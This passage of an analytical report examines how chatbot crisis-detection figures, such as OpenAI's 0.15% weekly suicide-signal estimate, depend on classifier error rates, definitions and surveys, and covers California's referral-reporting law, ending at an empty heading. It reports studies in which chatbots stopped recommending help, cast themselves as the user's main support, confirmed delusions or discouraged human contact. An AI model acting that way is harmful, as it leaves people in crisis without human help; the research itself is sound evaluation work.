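Recall also depends on how people write. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, note that people often express distress indirectly, yet about 91% of the crisis messages in their simulated test set stated the risk outright. Software that catches 95% of direct statements and 40% of indirect ones would have 90% recall on such a test set, but about 68% in use if half of real crisis messages were indirect. With 0.15% flagged and 99.95% specificity, 90% recall implies 0.9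 million real cases, while 68% implies 1.2 million.

The paper also tested only standalone messages, even though, by its account, safety filters fail more often in conversations with many turns. This is worrying because a user who hints at suicide over hundreds of messages may be in more danger than one who mentions it once. If the recall estimate is right, the correction can add such users back to the total, but it cannot identify them.

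Error rates measured in one place may not hold in another. When Nelson and colleagues applied their filter to a second dataset, specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. Edwards and colleagues advise using separate error rates for groups in which a test performs differently. A chatbot with users worldwide would probably need a separate correction for each major language.

### Signal, risk and harm

So far a "real" case has meant a user whose text contains the signal as the company defines it. It could also mean a user who was at risk, or one who came to harm. A novelist writing a suicide note for a character may include an explicit plan while being in no danger. A man who asks only for help finding a new home for his dog may be in serious danger without having written anything explicit. And most people who are at risk do not go on to die by suicide. The same set of flags therefore has a different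 precision under each of the three definitions.

It is much easier to judge whether a message shows a crisis than whether the person who wrote it is in one. In a study by Nelson and colleagues, two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which of 1,800 simulated messages showed a crisis, though the task was easier because the harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance. Nelson and colleagues also report that clinicians detect psychiatric crises in people only slightly better than chance, so a reviewer with only a transcript will often be unable to tell whether the user is in crisis.

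Later harm is a poor test of whether a flag was correct, though it sounds more objective. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of people who had been assessed for suicidal thoughts, some of whom later died by suicide. Expressing such thoughts had a recall of 41% for later suicide, meaning that about 60% of those who died had not expressed any when assessed. Precision, the share of people expressing such thoughts who later died by suicide, was 1.7% over an average of nine years, and only 0.3% in groups outside psychiatric care. A company that counted a flag as correct only if the user later died by suicide would classify almost every flag as a false alarm, including those for people in real distress.

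These numbers come from clinics and surveys and may not apply to chatbots, where people might admit things they would hide from a doctor. Recall ranged from 0% to 97% across the studies. People with suicide plans had about 8.5 times the odds of dying by suicide, compared with about three times for people with suicidal thoughts of unspecified seriousness. Only four studies looked at plans, but the result gives some reason to think that OpenAI's narrower category of explicit planning or intent is more informative than a count of every dark remark.

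Statistical models that use health records have the same problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Most models distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people well overall, but for most of the models, no more than 1% of the people they flagged died by suicide.

Newer methods have not made suicide much easier to predict. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* and found that the models flagged people who later died by suicide about ten times as often as people who did not. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. If a flag multiplies that risk by ten, about 999 of every 1,000 flagged people would not die by suicide that year.

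Spittal and colleagues also explain why some published results look much better. Many studies compare people who harmed themselves with a similar number who did not, so about half the sample are real cases, which greatly inflates precision. Recall was also higher in these studies: for self-harm it was 82%, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups. If a company tested its detector on a set in which half the messages were crisis messages, the precision it reported would have little bearing on live conversations.

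Precision also depends on which harm one counts. Simon and colleagues found in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018) that, among patients with risk scores in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. The model's precision was about 20 times as high for attempts as for deaths.

A signal's precision also depends on the length of follow-up. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* (2025), about 0.19% of the patients in the top 5% of predicted risk died by suicide within seven days, and 1.6% within 180 days. An outcome figure from an AI company would mean little unless the company stated which harm it counted and over what period.

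Successful interventions lower this kind of precision further. If 100 of 1,000 flagged people would have attempted suicide, and phone calls prevent half of those attempts, the measured precision drops from 10% to 5%, even though the detector flagged the same people.

Researchers disagree about whether low precision makes suicide prediction useless. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, because they miss many people who come to harm and direct intensive services largely to the wrong people. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) counters that precision will always be low for an outcome this rare, and that a prediction's usefulness depends on what a flag leads to. It cites an American analysis in which safety planning and a telephone call were worth their cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients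 would attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%.

The second argument is stronger when the response is harmless and takes little effort. Showing a helpline number to a thousand people is probably worthwhile if one of them calls it. The same thresholds are not suitable for a police visit, because police responding to a false alarm can frighten, injure or jail someone who was never dangerous.

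## Comparison with surveys, other companies and outside chat samples

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. This estimate would be easier to trust if an independent measurement produced a similar figure. The closest checks are population surveys, which ask people about suicide directly, and studies of chats from other chatbots or public collections. These sources use different units, periods and definitions, so the main task is deciding which numbers can be compared.

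### What population surveys suggest

The main American source is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which more than 60,000 people answered in 2025. According to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that publishes it, 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 1.8% made a plan and 0.9% attempted suicide. Rates among 12- to 17-year-olds were roughly two to three times as high, at 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%.

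Recent European surveys found slightly higher rates of suicidal thoughts. *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany* (Gonzalez-Alvarez, Talamo and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.0% of adults had suicidal thoughts within a year and 0.6% attempted suicide. In England, the rates among people aged 16 to 74 were 6.7% and 1.0%, according to *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm* (Butt, Randall and colleagues). The German survey asked whether people had "seriously thought" about taking their own lives, while the English survey also counted people who had thought about it but would not actually do it.

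Most ChatGPT users live outside Europe and the United States, and the international figures are lower. CSP's *Prevalence of suicide ideation* (2022), a Canadian briefing note, gives yearly rates of 2.0% for suicidal thoughts and 0.6% for plans in developed countries, and 2.1% and 0.7% in developing ones. *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries* traces the same rates for thoughts to World Health Organization surveys from 2001 to 2007, and warns that such data are particularly hard to compare between countries.

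None of these rates can be set directly beside OpenAI's. Someone who is suicidal for one week in March counts toward the survey's figure for the whole year, but toward at most one of ChatGPT's 52 weekly figures. The surveys also count people who told nobody at the time, whereas OpenAI can count only those who wrote something explicit to ChatGPT. A rough conversion has to allow for both:

weekly chat share = yearly survey share × (weeks affected ÷ 52) × share of those weeks in which the person tells ChatGPT

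If the American yearly rate of 1.8% for plans applied, the average person who made a plan would have to write about it explicitly to ChatGPT in 4.3 weeks of the year to produce the weekly figure of 0.15%. For instance, they might have the plan for ten weeks and mention it in four of them. With the older international rate of 0.6%, they would have to write about it in 13 weeks of the year.

Four weeks seems plausible to me as a matter of arithmetic but would be hard to prove, and 13 seems high.

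If the international rate is closer to the true rate for ChatGPT's users, they may be at higher risk than the people surveyed two decades ago, OpenAI's category may be wider than "made a plan," or some of its flags may be false. The category probably is wider, since it includes intent and planning that is only "potential." Using the American rate for serious thoughts, 5.3%, instead lowers the result to a week and a half.

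The conversion is too imprecise to show how many of OpenAI's signals are real. Depending on the software's error rates, the true share could be about 0.06% or 0.175% when the flagged share is 0.15%. If users make suicide plans at the same rate as Americans overall, those shares correspond to each person with a plan disclosing it in about two or five weeks of the year. Nobody knows enough about how suicidal people use ChatGPT to rule out either figure.

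Surveys that cover a shorter period are easier to compare with OpenAI's weekly figure. In Ireland, 3.8% of 1,983 adults reported suicidal or self-harm thoughts in the previous two weeks, according to *Mental health following an initial period of COVID-19 restrictions*. That is about 25 times OpenAI's weekly share. The Irish question covered two weeks instead of one, included self-harm and did not require a plan, and the pandemic may have raised the rate. Even so, the gap suggests that OpenAI's figure covers only a small part of the people who have such thoughts in a given week.

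Many of the others probably never raise the subject with a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. About a sixth of those, or roughly 3% of all respondents, did so at least weekly. Of those who had asked, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

Surveys also have errors. Only 22% of the people originally invited to the German study took part, and people in crisis may be less likely to answer. In England, participants generally reported more when typing answers into a laptop than when speaking to an interviewer. If people are also franker with a chatbot, some could tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts they would deny in a survey. Surveys of this kind also can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone more or less suicidal.

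### A public collection of ChatGPT conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely read private chats, but some collections are public. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from one such collection, WildChat. The team, from the research organization RAND and two Harvard-affiliated institutions, examined how much the count of mental health conversations depends on how they are defined.

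A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how far the user was seeking help, how clinical the language was, and how severe the distress was. A narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person who explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, covered 1,317 conversations (0.21%). A broad definition, which required only that mental health come up, even peripherally, covered 30,394 (4.90%), about 23 times as many.

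Neither figure is a crisis rate, because a student asking for help with exam anxiety could meet the narrow definition, and a short story with a depressed narrator could meet the broad one. The team scored the severity of distress but did not report the prevalence of crises separately. It recommends that future reports distinguish crisis conversations from clinical help-seeking and general emotional talk.

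It is also hard to correct these rates for the classifier's errors. Two people labeled 370 randomly selected conversations, and a third settled disagreements. Against their labels, the classifier had 87% recall, 95% specificity and 67% precision. Those percentages imply that it marked about 51 of the 370 conversations (14%) as related to mental health, but only 4.90% of the full collection met even the broad definition. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so the validation must have used a different cutoff or mix of chats. Correcting the 4.90% using the 95% specificity would give a prevalence slightly below zero.

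The human labels were also less reliable than they look. The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the conversations, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.65.

WildChat may not resemble ordinary ChatGPT use either. People whose chats end up in a public collection may be less likely to confide in the chatbot, and the collection contains too little information about users to correct for this. The study does establish the effect of the definition well, because that comparison uses the same conversations throughout.

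### 20,000 sessions on a mental health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting crises. It examined 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so this is not an outside study. The other two are at Northwestern and New York University. The users had agreed to share their data for research, and they may differ from those who declined.

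In the smallest but most useful part, clinicians read 600 randomly drawn sessions without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1.0%). With only six cases, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%. A language model acting as a judge had flagged all six, along with five sessions in which the clinicians found neither. Its precision was therefore 55%, and counting its flags would have put prevalence at 1.8%, nearly double the clinicians' figure.

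In the larger sample, the judge assessed every session four times, but the team changed the threshold for flagging a session between the two months. One positive result was enough in September, but the team required three in December because the lower threshold had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could review. The judge flagged 576 of the 10,000 September sessions and 224 of the 10,000 December ones. Of the September flags, 318 rested on one or two positive results, so 258 would have met the December threshold. Under that threshold, the number of flagged sessions fell from 258 to 224.

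Ash also has a separate safety classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources. It caught 456 of the 800 sessions that the judge had flagged. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of them. A count of banners would have left out all 80, although the chatbot offered crisis resources in its reply in 77 of them. One user devised a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the chatbot interpreted it correctly but the classifier did not flag it.

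That leaves three sessions, all about self-injury without suicidal intent, in which Ash offered no crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800, but many of those 800 sessions were false alarms. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the rate is 3.8%. Neither figure is the failure rate among all users at risk, because clinicians did not check the 456 sessions that the classifier had caught.

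The team also puts an upper limit of 0.50% on failures across all sessions, based on finding none in the random sample. But only about 1% of sessions involved any risk. Finding no failures among the six sampled sessions that did is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 46% in such sessions. The 77 successes in 80 harder cases make a rate near that unlikely, but the random sample alone can't rule it out.

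### Figures from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has published several percentages that readers might mistake for crisis rates. The best known comes from *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective," meaning that people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic roleplay. Anthropic used software to identify these conversations in a random sample of about 4.5 million, drawn from free and Pro accounts starting in April 2025.

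Most of the conversations in the 2.9% were about advice or coaching. A question about how to ask for a promotion could count the same as a conversation with a person in acute danger. The study left out creative writing, did not examine delusions and did not count users. A later Anthropic analysis, described in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, found that about 6% of a million conversations sought personal advice. That category included careers and personal finance, so the higher figure is not evidence that emotional use of Claude had doubled.

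A third study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring a crisis rate. Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They were studying whether chatbots distort people's beliefs and decisions, and rated users' vulnerability because it might make such distortion more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed "severe" vulnerability, a level that includes acute crisis and imminent safety concerns.

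This covers more than suicide, and nobody reported what share was suicidal. The validation doesn't help much, because although more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, the scale has only four levels. A conversation that a person rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would count as a success. An earlier screening step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which probably excluded many threats against other people.

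In the same study, Sharma and colleagues found "severe reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations. They were rating what Claude did, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information, so a conversation in which Claude gently corrected a delusional user would not count, but one in which it gave a healthy user fabricated facts might. The figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% of users with possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence.

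Anthropic's description of its classifier for possible suicidal thoughts, and for fiction about suicide, includes test scores for Claude's replies but not the share of users or conversations flagged. Google announced a redesigned crisis feature for its Gemini chatbot in April 2026. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* covers how the feature works and the lawsuits behind it, but not how often conversations trigger it.

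### Which differences are real

| Source | Unit | Period | Definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users | One week, 2025 | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages | One week, 2025 | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| SAMHSA | US adults | One year, 2025 | Made a suicide plan | 1.8% |
| SAMHSA | US 12- to 17-year-olds | One year, 2025 | Made a suicide plan | 5.1% |
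| CSP | People in developed / developing countries | One year, 2000s | Made a suicide plan | 0.6% / 0.7% |
| *Mental health following an initial period of COVID-19 restrictions* | Adults in Ireland | Two weeks | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts | 3.8% |
| McBain and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations | Whole collection | Real person seeking psychological help / any mental health content | 0.21% / 4.90% |
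| Stamatis and colleagues | Ash sessions | September and December 2025 | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury, confirmed by clinicians | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | From April 2025 | Emotional or personal support, including advice and coaching | 2.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations | One week, December 2025 | Severe vulnerability, including acute crisis | about 0.33% |

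The rates range from 0.05% to 5.1%, and much of that range comes from differences in definitions, units and periods. The two WildChat rates differ only in definition. The difference between OpenAI's weekly 0.15% and the yearly 1.8% for Americans could be due entirely to the longer period and to people not telling ChatGPT. Anthropic's 2.9% and OpenAI's suicide figures measure largely different things.

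Some differences between groups are probably real. In the same survey, American teenagers reported suicide plans nearly three times as often as adults. Headway, a mental health care company, found that 18.6% of 189,225 outpatients reported at their first visit that they had had some suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, almost five times the Irish rate over the same length of time. A chatbot that attracts teenagers or people looking for therapy should therefore have a higher rate than one used mainly for work, even if the two companies' software is equally good.

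That may explain part of the difference between Ash's 1.0% and Claude's 0.33%, although Ash's rate rests on six sessions and Claude's includes crises unrelated to suicide. About 40% of Claude conversations concern software development. If none of those showed severe vulnerability, the rate in the remaining conversations would be about one in 180, compared with one in 300 overall. A company could therefore lower its published rate by attracting more programmers, even if nothing improved for users in crisis.

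The figures in the table neither contradict nor confirm OpenAI's 0.15%. The most direct outside check would be to apply OpenAI's definition to a public collection such as WildChat and have clinicians read the results, but OpenAI would first have to publish that definition.

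## Studies of crisis detection and of what follows a referral

OpenAI doesn't report error rates for its crisis detection, but researchers can measure them for other detectors by having clinicians label a set of messages and comparing those labels with what the software flags. Other researchers have tested what chatbots do once they recognize a crisis, or asked people who turned to a chatbot in a crisis what they did next.

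### Verily's crisis filter

Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, tested the company's crisis filter on their 1,800 simulated messages, which were written by language models. Half of the messages showed a crisis: 100 for each of eight categories (suicide, self-harm, psychosis, violence toward others, abuse, neglect, eating disorders and substance misuse) and 100 that mixed several. They also ran two general-purpose filters on the same messages, one from OpenAI and one from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

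| Filter | Recall | Specificity | Missed, of 900 crisis messages | False alarms, of 900 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 523 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 217 | 220 |

OpenAI's recall across all eight categories understates how well its filter performs, because OpenAI did not design the filter to detect all of them. The filter caught 92% of the messages about violence toward others but only about 10% of those about neglect, which it isn't meant to find. Its recall for suicide, which it is meant to find, was only 67.5%. The filter is a tool for outside developers, and the team did not test the classifiers OpenAI runs on ChatGPT, so this figure doesn't show how many suicidal messages ChatGPT misses.

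Verily also had the advantage of writing the test. On 794 messages written by people and taken from an NVIDIA dataset, Verily's recall was 98.2%, compared with 88.2% for OpenAI and 90.7% for NVIDIA. Verily's specificity was no better than theirs. NVIDIA had an advantage on this set because it had trained its filter on some of the messages. Before the test, two clinicians changed the original labels on 55 of the 794 messages, so the answers counted as correct depended on who did the labeling.

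Verily's filter also labels the type of crisis, and it got at least one category wrong in 88 of the 898 messages it flagged. These errors matter if a company shows a helpline to suicidal users but considers calling the police about violent ones.

Because half the messages in both tests showed a crisis, Nelson and colleagues also projected each filter's precision for traffic in which crises are rarer. This is the row for Verily's filter, worked out for 100,000 messages:

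| Share of messages showing a crisis | Crisis messages | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 760 | 87% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,980 | 784 | 72% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 792 | 56% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 495 | 796 | 38% |

The number of false alarms barely changes as the number of real crises falls. The lowest rate in the projection is still ten times the 0.05% of messages in which OpenAI sees signs of suicidal thinking. At 0.05%, the same calculation gives a precision of about 6%.

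These projections are only as reliable as the specificity estimates used to make them. With the lower specificity from the second dataset, Verily's precision at a rate of 0.5% drops from 38% to 3.4%. On the first dataset, OpenAI's filter has a projected precision of 68% at that rate, even though it missed more than half the crises. Publishing only precision could therefore make OpenAI's filter look like the best of the three. But the 68% is based on a single false alarm, and its confidence interval runs from 30% to 95%.

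In a random sample of real Ash sessions, Stamatis and colleagues measured a specificity of 99.2% for the automated judge, the same as for Verily's filter, although they counted sessions instead of messages. The judge's precision of 55% is therefore close to the table's 56% for a crisis rate of 1%.

Given these numbers, Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should review the alerts.

### VERA-MH and its simulated users

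A chatbot that recognizes a crisis can still respond badly. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compares the test's grades with those of clinicians. The researchers all work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

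Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, which varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user talked about it. Language models then played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. On each point, they could rate the chatbot's behavior as best practice, as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, or as having high potential for harm.

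The clinicians gave the worst rating 24% of the time. In the automated judge's ratings, the most common serious failure, found in half the conversations, was not asking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority verdict, where 1 is perfect. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge is more reliable than a clinician, since a majority verdict evens out individual clinicians' quirks. When the team treated the judge as one more rater, agreement was 0.76.

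Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, compared with 71–77% for OpenAI's experts. But the Spring Health clinicians had a detailed rubric, training and feedback between rounds, and they all worked for the same company. When two disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." The rubric makes such splits more likely because one serious failing is enough for the worst rating.

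The team tested four language models as judges. The models detected 77% to 85% of the behavior that a majority of the clinicians considered potentially harmful, so a published safety score based on one of these judges would leave out roughly a fifth of it.

The rubric treats a false alarm as unlikely to cause harm and a missed risk as potentially very harmful. This makes sense when the worst result of a false alarm is that a chatbot asks an unnecessary question, but not when the result is a call to the police.

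The clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health concerns but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. Several raters noticed that the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the researchers' intended level only 36.5% of the time, so the test may not reliably include users who only hint at suicide. No profile represented anyone under 18.

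### How few suicide questions health benchmarks contain

Companies often report how their models do on general health benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer queries from six public benchmarks. Only 73 (0.39%) involved suicidal thoughts and 36 (0.19%) self-harm. Most of the 73 were posts from an online medical forum. Only nine came from the newest benchmarks, which use simulated conversations and data from wearable devices.

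A chatbot could fail all 73 queries and lose only 0.4 percentage points of its overall score if every query had equal weight. Even if it answered all nine of the newer ones well, its true failure rate on such queries could be as high as 34%.

The 73 queries, and especially the nine, are too few to measure anything precisely. Their low share is not itself a flaw, since it is higher than the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI sees suicidal signs. But a benchmark needs far more crisis cases than ordinary traffic would supply, and a separate score for them.

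Specialized tests like VERA-MH exist, so Rajkomar and colleagues overstate when they write that chatbots marketed for mental health support have not been evaluated for such situations, though this may be true of the six benchmarks they examined. Some specialized tests are now too easy to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. When Stamatis and colleagues reran four published safety tests, nearly every model scored close to 100% on two of them.

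### When the user declines help

Most tests check whether a chatbot offers help, but many people in crisis refuse it. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user refused it, up to ten times. The simulated user then changed the subject to medieval history.

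Every conversation included a recommendation of outside help, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. After that the chatbots behaved very differently. The average number of refusals after which they still recommended help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Four of the 17 show the variety:

| Chatbot | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations that recommended help again after the change of subject |
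|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |

How long a chatbot keeps recommending help is a poor measure of its attention to the user's safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models almost always asked but soon stopped recommending help. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers, and after the user's first refusal it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

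These differences would distort any count of referrals, including the yearly totals California will require. Before the change of subject, the same simulated user would receive about 11 recommendations from Gemini 3.7 Flash and one from Claude Opus 5.5. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact another person, which is broader than a crisis referral. But a chatbot that keeps repeating a helpline number would raise its referral count in the same way.

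The chatbots were only slightly more persistent when the danger was greater. They kept recommending help through an average of 4.3 refusals when the user had stated an intention to die, compared with 3.0 when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The team tested five of the chatbots in two versions, and each newer version stopped recommending help sooner than the older one. For OpenAI's two pairs, average persistence fell by about half.

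It is unclear whether that is a step backward, because nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat a suggestion the user has rejected. Asking why the user doesn't want help seems more promising, and suicide prevention courses for laypeople teach something similar. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help.

The scripted user had no age or history and never softened or explained a refusal, though a real person might. The team reached the models through a programming interface, without the extra instructions and safety systems that a consumer app may add. The results are good evidence of how differently the underlying models behave, but they don't show how often ChatGPT or Gemini drops the subject with real users.

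### What people do after seeing a referral

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) measured how often displaying a helpline ad was followed by a call. For 16 days in 2019, an ad for the American suicide hotline appeared when people searched Google for terms related to suicide. Google displayed the ad 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, or one call for every 163 displays.

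The share of *people* who called may have been higher, because one person could see the ad several times. Some may also have called the number in Google's own hotline banner, which it often shows. A referral within a chatbot conversation might work better than an ad, or worse if the user came to the chatbot to avoid talking to a person. But the count of 16,505 displays would clearly be a bad estimate of how many people got help.

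The people in most danger may be the least likely to respond. In a later Australian campaign by the same team, people who searched for explicitly suicidal phrases clicked on the ad 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for people who searched for help with suicidal thoughts.

The evidence on chatbots comes from people's own accounts. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written testimonies from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. After using the chatbot, 60% of the 53 took what the researchers considered a positive step: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept referring them to one. One person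 complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline," and went to sleep without calling.

At the rate in the Google campaign, 53 displays would produce an average of 0.3 calls, so zero helpline contacts among 53 people is not very surprising. The 60% isn't a success rate for chatbots, because some of these people would have called a friend or a therapist anyway. The researchers recruited people through a mental health charity, only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, and people who died could not take part. The testimonies date from May and June 2025, before OpenAI's October update.

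*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger survey. The team analyzed Reddit posts to decide what to ask, then surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%). About a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, worried that nobody would look after him if they were hospitalized, a problem that a helpline number does little to solve.

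A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of the participants, and nearly all of them thought chatbots should do so. Yet the team detected no link between this suggestion and contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, and the confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.86 is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. People whose chatbot suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. This doesn't prove that the suggestion worked, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one.

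The survey also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a person who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Participants without suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a connection to a human over replies that continued the conversation. Among participants with two or more signs of high risk, that preference almost disappeared. A company that designed its escalations around the average user's preferences could therefore misjudge what the people most likely to experience an escalation want.

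Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from chatbots as other participants, but they more often said a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to people or reinforced an unfounded belief. The answers rely on participants' memories of the past year, and the survey can't show whether chatbots made anyone worse or whether people in worse condition had different conversations.

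The effect of a missing referral is hard to judge. In one of the three Ash sessions without crisis resources, the user had wanted to cut themselves and later wrote that after the conversation "the urge went away." The session was a failure by the study's definition, even though the user reported feeling better. The urge might have passed without Ash, or a referral might have helped more.

Randomly assigning people to different responses is the best way to find out which one helps. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, ran such a trial on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test there, and 70% of them score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial tested whether a short exercise addressing people's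 reasons for not calling would lead more of them to make contact. An AI company could test its referrals this way, but it would need the helpline's cooperation to learn who called, and a follow-up with both groups to learn whether anyone was better off.

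## California's annual crisis-referral report

From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots in California will have to tell the state how many crisis referrals they issue each year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), on October 13, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. Publishing these figures will be mandatory, but companies will still decide much of what goes into them.

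### Who has to report

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, so a company based elsewhere can be an operator. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that can't discuss subjects like self-harm, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

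It is less clear whether a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the definition was vague and asked whether a chatbot that runs a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Companion chatbots* (2025), replied that the phrase refers to the sense of belonging people get from friends, partners and family. The committee thought it essential that the bill cover general-purpose chatbots because people form such attachments to them, and cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

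Legislators later widened the exemptions, but only for bots used solely for an exempt purpose, which doesn't seem to describe ChatGPT. In 2026 they named a second companion chatbot law after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, so they evidently think the definition includes it. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), expects continuing doubt about which general-purpose products the first law covers. The definitions may also have changed slightly since then, because LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records a September 2026 law that amends the section containing them.

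### What the report must contain

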